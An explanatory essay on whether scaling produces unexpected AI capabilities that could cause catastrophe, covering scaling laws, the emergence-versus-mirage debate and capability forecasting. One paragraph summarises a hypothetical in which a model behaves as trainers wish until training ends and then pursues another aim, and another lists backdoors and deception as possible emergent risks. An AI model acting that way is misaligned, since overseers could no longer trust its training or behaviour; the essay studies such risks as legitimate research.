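# Unexpected AI Capabilities and Catastrophic Risk: How Degree, Scale and Timing Matter

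## The argument that unexpected capabilities could lead to catastrophe

The developers of a large AI model cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do. They choose its size, its training data and the amount of computing power, then test it to find out which tasks it has mastered, and some of the results surprise them. Since about 2021, several researchers have argued that an unexpected capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, could be dangerous and could appear before anyone had prepared a defence. The most extreme concern is catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital infrastructure or a lasting loss of human control.

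Other researchers accept that models gain unexpected abilities, but argue that the danger depends on how large the jump in ability is, how widely it takes effect and how much time there is to respond. A new ability may be trivial, or it may be serious but stay in one laboratory for a year while people work on defences. More sceptical researchers doubt that the surprises are significant. The dispute arises because developers can easily predict the overall result of training but not which specific abilities a model will gain.

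### Scaling, and what the loss curve leaves out

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the program works through an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares this task to autocomplete.

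Developers track a model's progress with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a single word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text.

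Scaling a model means giving it more parameters and more text, which also increases its training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the models that use the most compute, this total has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations.

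As compute grows, the loss falls along a power law, roughly

L ≈ a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If b is 0.05, that factor is about 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 percent. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describe how closely real models follow such a line across several orders of magnitude. There are conditions. Parameters, data and compute have to grow in the right proportions, because a shortage of one holds back the gains from the others. And the line cannot run on forever, since text contains some randomness that no model can predict away.

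Much of the curve's smoothness comes from averaging, which also makes the curve a poor guide to particular skills. Suppose that sums with three-digit numbers account for one word in a million of the text, and that a model learns to do them, so that its loss on those words drops from 2.3 to 0.1. The average loss falls by about two millionths, which is too little to see on the curve, even though the model has gone from useless to competent at these sums. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a given day.

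Their best-known example is in fact three-digit addition, in versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 percent, and the 175-billion version 80 percent. Someone extrapolating from the small versions would have forecast close to nothing. (Researchers dispute how abrupt such changes really are, since a good deal depends on how one scores the answers.)

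Pretraining is also no longer the only way for a model to gain new abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. They note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The pretraining curve cannot show such a gain, because prompting does not change the model's parameters.

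### Where the worry comes from

The idea that more of the same can turn into something different comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that ordinary matter obeys the laws of elementary particles, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. He was arguing against the belief that once scientists know these laws, everything else is application.

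One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, doing so at a measurable rate, and sugar molecules of about 40 atoms never do. The same physical laws govern all of these molecules. Physicists also had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

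This supports only limited conclusions about AI. In the molecules, a rate declines step by step while the behaviour changes in kind, so a change can be qualitative without being abrupt. Anderson also warned that there might be "no useful parallel" between his simple physical cases and truly complex biological and cultural ones. The lesson that does carry over to AI is that knowing the rule for a whole system is not enough to list what the system will do.

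Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to AI risk in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He expected new behaviours to appear routinely as models grew, some of them quite suddenly. His example was hacking, which could allow new forms of misuse "without sufficient time to respond". He estimated that new AI capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to react to a technology. The full policy response to the coronavirus pandemic took over a year. He added that developers build many products on a few large models, so a flaw in one of those models is widespread and hard to fix. His estimate of how fast capabilities spread is based on a few harmless abilities, and it may not transfer to dangerous ones, which developers have more reason to hold back.

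The following January, Steinhardt (2022) opened a series of essays with *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, which used Anderson's point to challenge people who forecast AI by extending trend lines. He listed four breaks with earlier experience: cheap storage made machine learning practical around 1995, computing power let deep neural networks pull ahead around 2015, models became able to pick up a task from a few examples in 2020, and in 2021 some networks were found to generalise suddenly after very long training. Because the gaps between these breaks are shrinking, he argued, we should expect more of them. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence, however, and he conceded that selection and recency bias probably skewed the list.

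In another essay of the series, *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), Steinhardt illustrates the danger with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi assembled in Chicago. At 56 layers the pile would do nothing, but at 57, if left unsupervised, it would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone in the vicinity. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and careful monitoring, and he had cadmium rods ready to damp the reaction. In Steinhardt's view, AI developers had no counterpart to the rods and no way to measure how close they were to such a threshold.

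A *harm threshold* is the level of capability at which a given kind of catastrophe becomes feasible. The *margin* is the distance between the best current model and that threshold. For a riverside town, the threshold is the top of the levee, and the margin is the height of the levee above the water. Fermi knew his margin to within a layer. It's unclear whether AI has thresholds as sharp as his, since more skill at designing a weapon, for example, might only raise the odds of success gradually.

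Most of that essay concerns a stranger scenario, in which a model plans ahead well enough to behave as its trainers wish until training ends, and then pursues some other aim. Steinhardt thought the story unlikely as written, partly because nobody had shown why training would produce such a single-minded optimiser. But it illustrates the difference between capability and propensity, which matters for the wider argument. A *capability* is what a model can do when people prompt it properly and give it the right tools and enough computation, whether or not it tends to do it. A locksmith can open a stranger's front door even if she never would. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do when left to act, as some drivers tend to speed on an empty road. An unexpected capability is enough for harm if a criminal intends to misuse it. Steinhardt's scenario also requires the model to have a bad propensity,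 which has to be established separately.

Ganguli and colleagues described a different kind of surprise, in which a model already has an ability but nobody has prompted it to use it. They had language models predict which defendants would reoffend, using records from a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, though they were explicit that no one should use a model this way. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm with a reputation for racial bias. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy had risen gradually with model size, so a capability can grow without a sudden jump and still be a surprise if nobody thought to measure it.

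They also explained why developers would press on regardless. Developers can predict a large model's loss, which makes it a fairly safe investment even though they can't predict all its capabilities. Scientific curiosity and prestige are further motives. About a year after GPT-3, organisations in Israel, China, South Korea, the United States and Britain announced models on the same scale in quick succession.

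In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the field its standard term, "emergent abilities", for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They argued briefly that risks could emerge in the same way, because abilities can appear without anyone deliberately training for them. They gave hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful content as possible examples, including some that might exist only in future models.

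People sometimes draw stronger conclusions from this passage than it supports. Most of its evidence concerns ordinary social harms, and the findings are mixed. Larger models memorised more of their training data. They did better on one test of gender bias, but on another, bias could grow with size when the context was ambiguous. On a test of truthfulness, larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, but the largest version of Gopher, a DeepMind model, did far better than chance on a multiple-choice version. None of these findings involves harm close to mass death. The passage makes it reasonable to expect unforeseen risks, but it does not show how large they would be.

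### The five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Further scaling will bring capabilities that developers do not forecast.
2. Some of these capabilities will be large enough to cross a harm threshold.
3. They will reach many systems before anyone understands them.
4. Safeguards will not be ready in time.
5. A capability that meets these conditions can cause a catastrophe.

The second premise compares the margin with the *jump*, which is how far a new model lies above the earlier trend, measured in months of progress at the earlier pace. If the margin is 12 months, a jump of 4 months leaves the threshold 8 months away, while a jump of 15 months crosses it. Steady progress would also cross the threshold, but only after a year, and the 15-month jump removes that year.

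The third premise is about *exposure*, which is how many copies, users, runs and connected systems a capability reaches. Contaminated flour makes more people ill if it comes from a national brand than from a village mill. Exposure in AI can be very large. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. The fourth premise is about timing. Safeguards come too late if the warning time is shorter than the response time. The warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a dangerous capability to the first serious harm it could do. The response time is how long it takes to put working safeguards in place once someone sees the sign.

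The fifth premise is more than a formality, because crossing a harm threshold only makes a catastrophe feasible. For one to happen, a person must still attempt it or a system must have the propensity to cause it, and the remaining obstacles must fail.

All five conditions must hold for the same capability, which may be rare, but the risk of catastrophe can still be substantial over many surprises, even if most are harmless. In an invented example, one surprise in ten crosses a harm threshold, half of those spread before anyone understands them, safeguards come late for half of those that spread, and one in ten of the remaining cases ends in catastrophe. Each surprise then has a 1 in 400 chance of ending in catastrophe, but over a hundred independent surprises, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22 percent. The conditions also aren't independent, since a capability that lands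 far past a threshold is likely to give less warning than one that approaches it gradually.

### The reply from degree, scale and timing

People who give this reply accept that developers will keep being surprised, but they don't think the rest of the argument follows from this. For example, it was a surprise that a language model could add three-digit numbers, though any pocket calculator can do it. Knowing that a capability was unexpected doesn't tell us whether it is near a harm threshold, how far it will spread or how long a defence would take. They therefore treat the second, third and fourth premises as separate empirical claims, each of which needs its own evidence and might be true of one capability but false of another.

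This is closer to the original worry than it may sound, because Steinhardt was already concerned with lead time. He compares the pace of AI with that of institutions to try to support the premises about spread and safeguards. Both sides can accept the form of the argument while disagreeing about how often its conditions are all met at once.

Those who worry about catastrophe can reply that the size of a surprise is hard to predict. If developers can't tell which capability is coming, it's not obvious how they could tell that it will be a small one. Past jumps give some guidance, and a good measurement of the margin would too, but the margin is difficult to measure in just the cases that matter. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with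 biological weapons. Both sides can cite this episode. The companies did not know where the threshold was and, unlike Fermi, had no instruments to locate it. But they also acted before release, on suspicion alone, which is an example of a working response.

### The sceptical view

Sceptics go further and dispute the surprises themselves, some of them on the grounds of measurement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 Stanford paper that makes this case, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit on the addition task, the sudden leap became a steady climb, from which they could predict the original all-or-nothing score. If that holds generally, the surprises come from crude scoring, and better metrics should remove most of them.

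The other version concerns the world outside the laboratory, where a surprising test score might change very little for a long time. Models often do worse on real work than on tests, and organisations take time to adopt them. Bengio and colleagues write that medical AI systems that match doctors at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years to come into wide use, because of approvals, integration and training.

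| Premise | The original worry | Degree, scale and timing | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unforecast capabilities will come | Affirms | Grants | Denies: better metrics would show them coming |
| 2. Some will cross a harm threshold | Affirms | Denies that it follows from premise 1; asks whether the jump exceeds the margin | Denies: test scores overstate real ability |
| 3. They will spread before anyone understands them | Affirms | Denies that it follows; asks how fast exposure grows | Denies: adoption is slow |
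| 4. Safeguards will be late | Affirms | Denies that it follows; compares warning time with response time | Denies: gradual change leaves time |
| 5. Such a capability can cause a catastrophe | Affirms | Grants, if the conditions are met | Can grant it, since the conditions never come together |

The point about measurement is valid, but it proves less than some people think. As CSET observes, a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The Stanford group also built its smoother metrics after others had found the jumps. It is unclear whether anyone could pick the right metric beforehand for something as complex as planning a biological attack, and no metric helps with a capability that nobody thought to test.

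Slow adoption offers even less reassurance, because adoption is much slower among the institutions that would have to defend themselves than among the people most likely to misuse a new capability. Criminals don't wait for regulators as hospitals do. Coding assistants, which needed no regulator's approval, spread widely among software developers within one to four years. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and attackers with links to states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations by the end of 2025.

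## Whether capabilities appear suddenly or only seem to

Part of the dispute about scoring comes from the word "emergent", which people use for at least four different things. They may mean that an ability appeared suddenly as models grew, that nobody forecast it, that nobody deliberately trained the model to have it, or that it went unnoticed in a finished model. Many surprises have several of these features, so it's easy to argue that an ability has one and conclude that it has another.

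An ability can appear suddenly without surprising anyone. Three Stanford researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten characters and gave credit only when a network got several characters in a row right. The ability seemed to switch on at a certain size, as the researchers had intended. By contrast, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, surprised the public when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, although the victory followed years of gradual improvement, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng points out in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*.

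Nobody sets out to train models to memorise text, but memorisation is neither sudden nor unexpected. Researchers have tried to use small models to forecast which passages a large model will memorise from its training text, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

It's harder to find an example of an ability that goes unnoticed but is neither sudden nor unexpected, because people usually test for the abilities they expect. It would take something like a company training a model to translate Welsh and getting the steady improvement it expected, but not realising this because a faulty answer key marks good translations wrong. The closest real case is GPT-3's ability to reason step by step without worked examples, though it has other features besides going unnoticed. Wei and colleagues list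 it among the model's abilities and credit the finding to a 2022 paper, two years after OpenAI presented GPT-3.

### How Wei and colleagues identified emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues mostly collected other researchers' published results. For each task, they plotted test scores against training compute, on a scale where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. Each point was one finished model. They called an ability emergent if the score stayed close to random guessing up to some size and then rose well above it. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples and then a new question, with no further training.

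On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to score above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10^23. The same ability can therefore appear at different scales in different models. Wei and colleagues note that better training data, for example, might lower the scale needed.

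One of their cases shows that a failure can mislead researchers. Even the largest GPT-3 model, when given one example, scored no better than chance at judging how a word is used in context. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's architecture and suggested training a different kind of model. Google later scored above chance without that change, using PaLM, which was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

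These graphs have few points, which makes it hard to tell how sudden a change is. The 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 differ about thirteenfold in training compute, and there is no version in between, so nobody can tell whether the score jumped or rose steadily. The *International AI Safety Report* found that training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a thirteenfold increase takes about 19 months, so a change that looks sudden on the graph may be gradual in time.

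Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved even among small models whose test scores were close to random. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't have long answers that a model could get partly right.

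### What happens under a smoother metric

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a theory that they could test. Suppose a model has probability p of getting one token right, where a token is a word or part of a word. As the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly. If the test requires L tokens in a row to be right, and errors are independent, then

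accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

With five tokens, increasing p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3 percent to 59 percent. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in direct proportion to the change in p. The same model therefore appears to have acquired a new ability when scored by accuracy, but only to make somewhat fewer errors when scored by the number of wrong tokens.

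The theory has an answer to the objection about classification tasks, which can produce a jump for a different reason. A multiple-choice test gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest, and otherwise none. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

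The Stanford group tested the theory in three ways. They began with arithmetic, asking four GPT-3 models to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. Giving partial credit removed the jump, as CSET describes. The group also generated many more questions, because a model that answers 1 in 1,000 correctly will usually get none right on a 100-question test. On the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance.

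They then looked at published results from BIG-Bench. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two harsh metrics, one requiring an exact match with the correct text and the other the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent by hand. In their third test, they deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, including the one with handwritten characters.

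The 92 percent figure is the share of claimed abilities that appeared under those two metrics, not the share that disappeared under a smoother one. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't rescore most of the models because the models' owners had not released the outputs. They could rescore LaMDA, and its jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The 92 percent also depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, although it often scores one task in several ways, which helps Schaeffer and colleagues' case.

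They also worried that some of the apparent jumps could be due to chance. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models give some 88,000 combinations, and a few of the resulting curves would probably look like jumps even if nothing unusual had happened.

The paper concludes cautiously that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have others that are emergent. Schaeffer made a much stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which reported his view that people could perhaps stop worrying about the safety risk from unpredictable abilities. The experiments don't establish that claim.

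### A task that must succeed 32 times over

Ng draws a similar conclusion. He imagines a model that has to get ten digits right, as if opening a combination lock. If its chance on each digit improves gradually, its chance of getting all ten will seem to jump, but anyone who counts correct digits will see steady progress. He expects harmful abilities to grow gradually too, so he thinks developers who keep testing their models will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

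Some tasks fail if any step fails, just as a combination lock stays shut if one digit is wrong. A simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models has 32 steps. If a task of that length requires every step to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is p^32.

| Success per step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
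| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a long task rises from 90 to 99 percent, its success rate on the whole task can rise from 1 in 29 to almost 3 in 4.

Suppose the error rate per step starts at 20 percent and halves every year. The chance of completing the task is then 0.08 percent in the first year, 3 percent in the second, 19 percent in the third and 44 percent in the fourth. A tester who tried the whole task 100 times in the first year would most likely see no successes, and might report that the model lacked the ability. A tester who measured each step separately would see a success rate of 80 percent in the first year and 90 percent in the second, and could work out the later chances of completing the whole task.

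Ng is right that smooth progress makes a warning possible, but only if somebody knows what the steps are and measures them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. In his view, many real tasks, especially ones that need reasoning, are like the hurdle. People often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

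Even a tester who knows every step of a task can misjudge a model's chance of completing it by averaging the success rates of the steps. Suppose a model succeeds 99 percent of the time on each of 31 steps but only 1 percent of the time on the last one. Its average is 96 percent, which would suggest a 27 percent chance of completing all 32 steps if they were equally hard, but the true chance is 0.7 percent. If the model then learns the last step as well as the others, its average rises by only three points, while its chance of completing the task rises to 72 percent.

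A model can also make the jump without any training. If it can recognise a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 90 percent to 99 percent. Its success rate on the whole task then rises from 3 percent to 72 percent. Real attackers may not get this benefit, since a failed step could set off an alarm. But better tools could have a similar effect on a model that its developer has already tested and released.

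Recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, shows a similar pattern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. After this training, the models could solve 22.6 percent of the tasks they had previously been classed as unable to solve. Their average success rate on those tasks rose from 0 to 0.60, which the paper explains by the way errors in individual steps multiply. But a measured rate of zero can hide a small true one, so some of these abilities may not have been entirely new.

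Whether an all-or-nothing score is the right measure depends on the harm. CSET's defence of that score holds if someone releases a model to attack a network by itself and every step must work. But a skilled criminal using the same model can supply the missing steps. A model that reliably gets through 25 steps may already be useful to that person, and the danger grows more gradually than the score suggests. In fraud, a swindler can profit from a small success rate by contacting more people.

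### Abrupt changes inside models

The arithmetic so far assumes that the underlying skill improves smoothly, which isn't always true. Barez and colleagues accept that scoring explains some reported jumps, but they point to others on continuous metrics and in the internal workings of a single model. Most of these occur while one model is being trained, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

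The best-studied example involves induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads draw information from earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway". Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses what it has already read. This measure changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The ordinary loss curve showed only a small bump.

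The researchers also tested whether induction heads caused the change. An induction head normally relies on another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one. When the researchers built the missing part into the architecture, one-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that something real changed inside the models. But in later experiments, which Barez and colleagues also describe, many heads developed this behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

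Grokking follows a similar pattern. Researchers train a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 equals 2. The network soon gets all its training sums right but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it starts to get the new sums right too. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a trained network, identified the method it had learned, and looked for traces of that method in copies saved earlier in training. The method had developed gradually throughout the time the network's score on new sums was flat. The score rose only when the method was complete, and the network then lost the answers it had memorised.

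This gives some support to Ng, since a sign of the ability appeared before the network's answers showed it. However, the researchers knew what to look for only because they already had a finished network. No one has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain level, and Barez and colleagues cite their work as evidence of sharp changes on continuous metrics. If the pattern is general, a developer who knew the critical level could use the loss curve to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach it. But developers learn the level from models that have already crossed it. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi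 and Kasneci (2025) add that loss can become completely unrelated to ability when the test material differs from the training data.

Chance also affects whether a capability seems to appear suddenly. Before training starts, a program fills the network with random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many models at each size that differed only in such random choices, then tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Depending on the seed, performance could jump suddenly or climb smoothly across the same series of sizes.

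Tiny differences may be enough to change the result. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing one starting value by about 10^-10 had as much effect as replacing all of them.

The results on random seeds can support both sides. A jump between two sizes may mean only that the larger model had a favorable seed, and the share of models that succeed can rise gradually with size. But when a developer trains a single very large model, that model either has the ability or lacks it, and smaller models may show only how likely it is to have it.

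In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when such abilities appear in Pythia, a family of small public language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models at the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did, and when they learned it varied by seed. In the models that learned it, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

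To find the cause, they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that had the ability and put them into the copy just before it, which recovered most of the gain. Their main tests used one prompt per task, though, and progress can still be hard to see in a probability. An improvement from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. The loss would show that improvement, and in a separate experiment with artificial data, it also fell in sharp steps. The evidence that abilities can really appear suddenly is therefore fairly strong, but it covers only simple skills in small models.

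Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in a still smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on Shakespeare one character at a time and tracked the words it produced. Several statistics, including word length and the number of correct words, changed together early in training, while the loss curves showed no obvious break. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. Smooth progress on letters could therefore produce a fairly sharp change in words, just as it does with digits in a sum.

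### What would show that a dangerous ability is abrupt

Schaeffer and colleagues propose the demanding standard that a real emergent ability should appear on every reasonable metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds across different prompts and parts of the test, and if there is evidence of a mechanism.

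For the 32-step attack, testers would have to choose their metrics before seeing any results. They could record success on the whole attack, success on each step from a correct starting point, the loss on the correct commands, and the amount of expert help needed to finish. They would also need a closely spaced series of models, each with perhaps 50 percent more compute than the last, and several seeds at each size. They would need about 3,000 attempts per model to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success if the true success rate is 1 in 1,000.

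If any of these measures rose before the ability appeared, someone could have seen the warning. The ability would count as abrupt if all of them stayed flat across several model sizes and then rose together at the next, for most seeds and prompts, and if disabling a newly formed mechanism removed the ability.

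## How well new capabilities can be forecast

The first premise is that scaling will bring capabilities developers do not forecast. This depends on how good their forecasts are, whether or not new abilities appear abruptly.

Forecasting works best when existing models can already do part of the task. OpenAI used models trained with up to a thousand times less compute to predict the average result of GPT-4, released in 2023, on a set of programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that results on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly. Performance is much harder to forecast on a task where every existing model still does no better than chance, and a dangerous capability that nobody has seen yet may well involve such a task.

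### From compute to loss to score

The standard forecasting method has two stages. A company that plans a large model first trains a series of small ones with different amounts of compute, and fits a power law that links compute to pretraining loss. It then tests the same small models on, say, a science exam, and fits a second curve, usually a straight line or an S-shape, that links loss to exam score. To forecast the large model's score, it uses the first curve to predict the loss from the planned compute, and the second to predict the score from that loss.

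The second curve can magnify a small error in the first. In an invented example, suppose that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − 2)))

where L is the loss. A predicted loss of 2.00 gives a score of 50 percent. If the loss turns out to be 1.95, which is only 2.5 percent lower, the score is 73 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, skip the loss and fit the score directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

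Here Q is the fraction of correct answers, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises a score from 50 to 65 percent. The researchers fitted this law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on grade-school maths. In a separate comparison, the two-stage method's errors were about three times as large as the direct law's.

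The direct law can't predict performance on a task if all the small models score at chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such results were too noisy to fit. The law also depends on the training data. When they trained models only on general web text, scores on code and maths stayed at chance.

Their twelve tests may also be easier to predict than most. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

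Small changes in the set-up could change the result. On a test of common sense, scores changed direction in one research group's data but followed a clean curve in another's. Among other differences, the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices. In the second group's data, scores on a set of yes-or-no questions seemed to show no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

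The 39 percent figure does not mean that 61 percent of future abilities will surprise developers. All 46 tasks come from a single study, and a forecaster who sees scattered results at least knows not to trust the curve. The worst case is a curve that looks clean until it breaks. Lourie and colleagues also think that better techniques might make these forecasts more reliable.

Even the first stage, predicting loss from compute, needs more care than researchers usually take. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. For each size, they tried many combinations of training settings, such as how far each update moves the parameters. They could not estimate a law reliably with 16 combinations per size, but with 256 they got one that was accurate when checked on a model of 268 million parameters. But when they extended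 several independently fitted laws much further, the predictions differed widely.

This study relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities when trained on the same data. It does not predict capabilities itself. If a developer changes the training data between generations, models with the same loss can no longer be assumed to have the same abilities.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

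Performance on multiple-choice exams is hard to forecast, even though the model only has to pick from a short list. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five families of models and twelve exams to find out where the predictability is lost.

The researchers started with the probability a model gives the right answer out of everything it could write. The logarithm of this probability follows compute closely. On one set of school science questions, about 90 percent had a correlation with compute above 0.75, where 1 means that the two always rise together. The next step in scoring the exam is to discard everything except the listed options and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40 percent had such a strong correlation. Marking each answer as right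 or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The rescaling does this because it takes account of the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. A small model gives Canberra a probability of 10 percent and Sydney 8 percent, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives Canberra 20 percent and Sydney 25 percent, so it gets the question wrong even though it has doubled the probability of the right answer. To forecast the grade, one would also have to forecast the probability of every wrong option, which the pretraining loss doesn't provide.

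Schaeffer had used the Brier score a year earlier to smooth out apparent jumps, but it doesn't solve the prediction problem because it also depends on the wrong answers. A metric can therefore make progress look smooth without making it easy to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting separate scaling laws for the wrong answers.

### Learning from many models at once

A single developer's series of small models has only a few members, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 public models from 21 families. They compared the models' scores on standard tests and found that three underlying measures accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first of these, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent by itself. In simplified form, they fitted two equations:

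ability = θ · log C + ν

logit(score) = β · ability + α

The logit transformation turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. All families share the same β and α for a given task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The same method predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. The predictions were still accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of the time.

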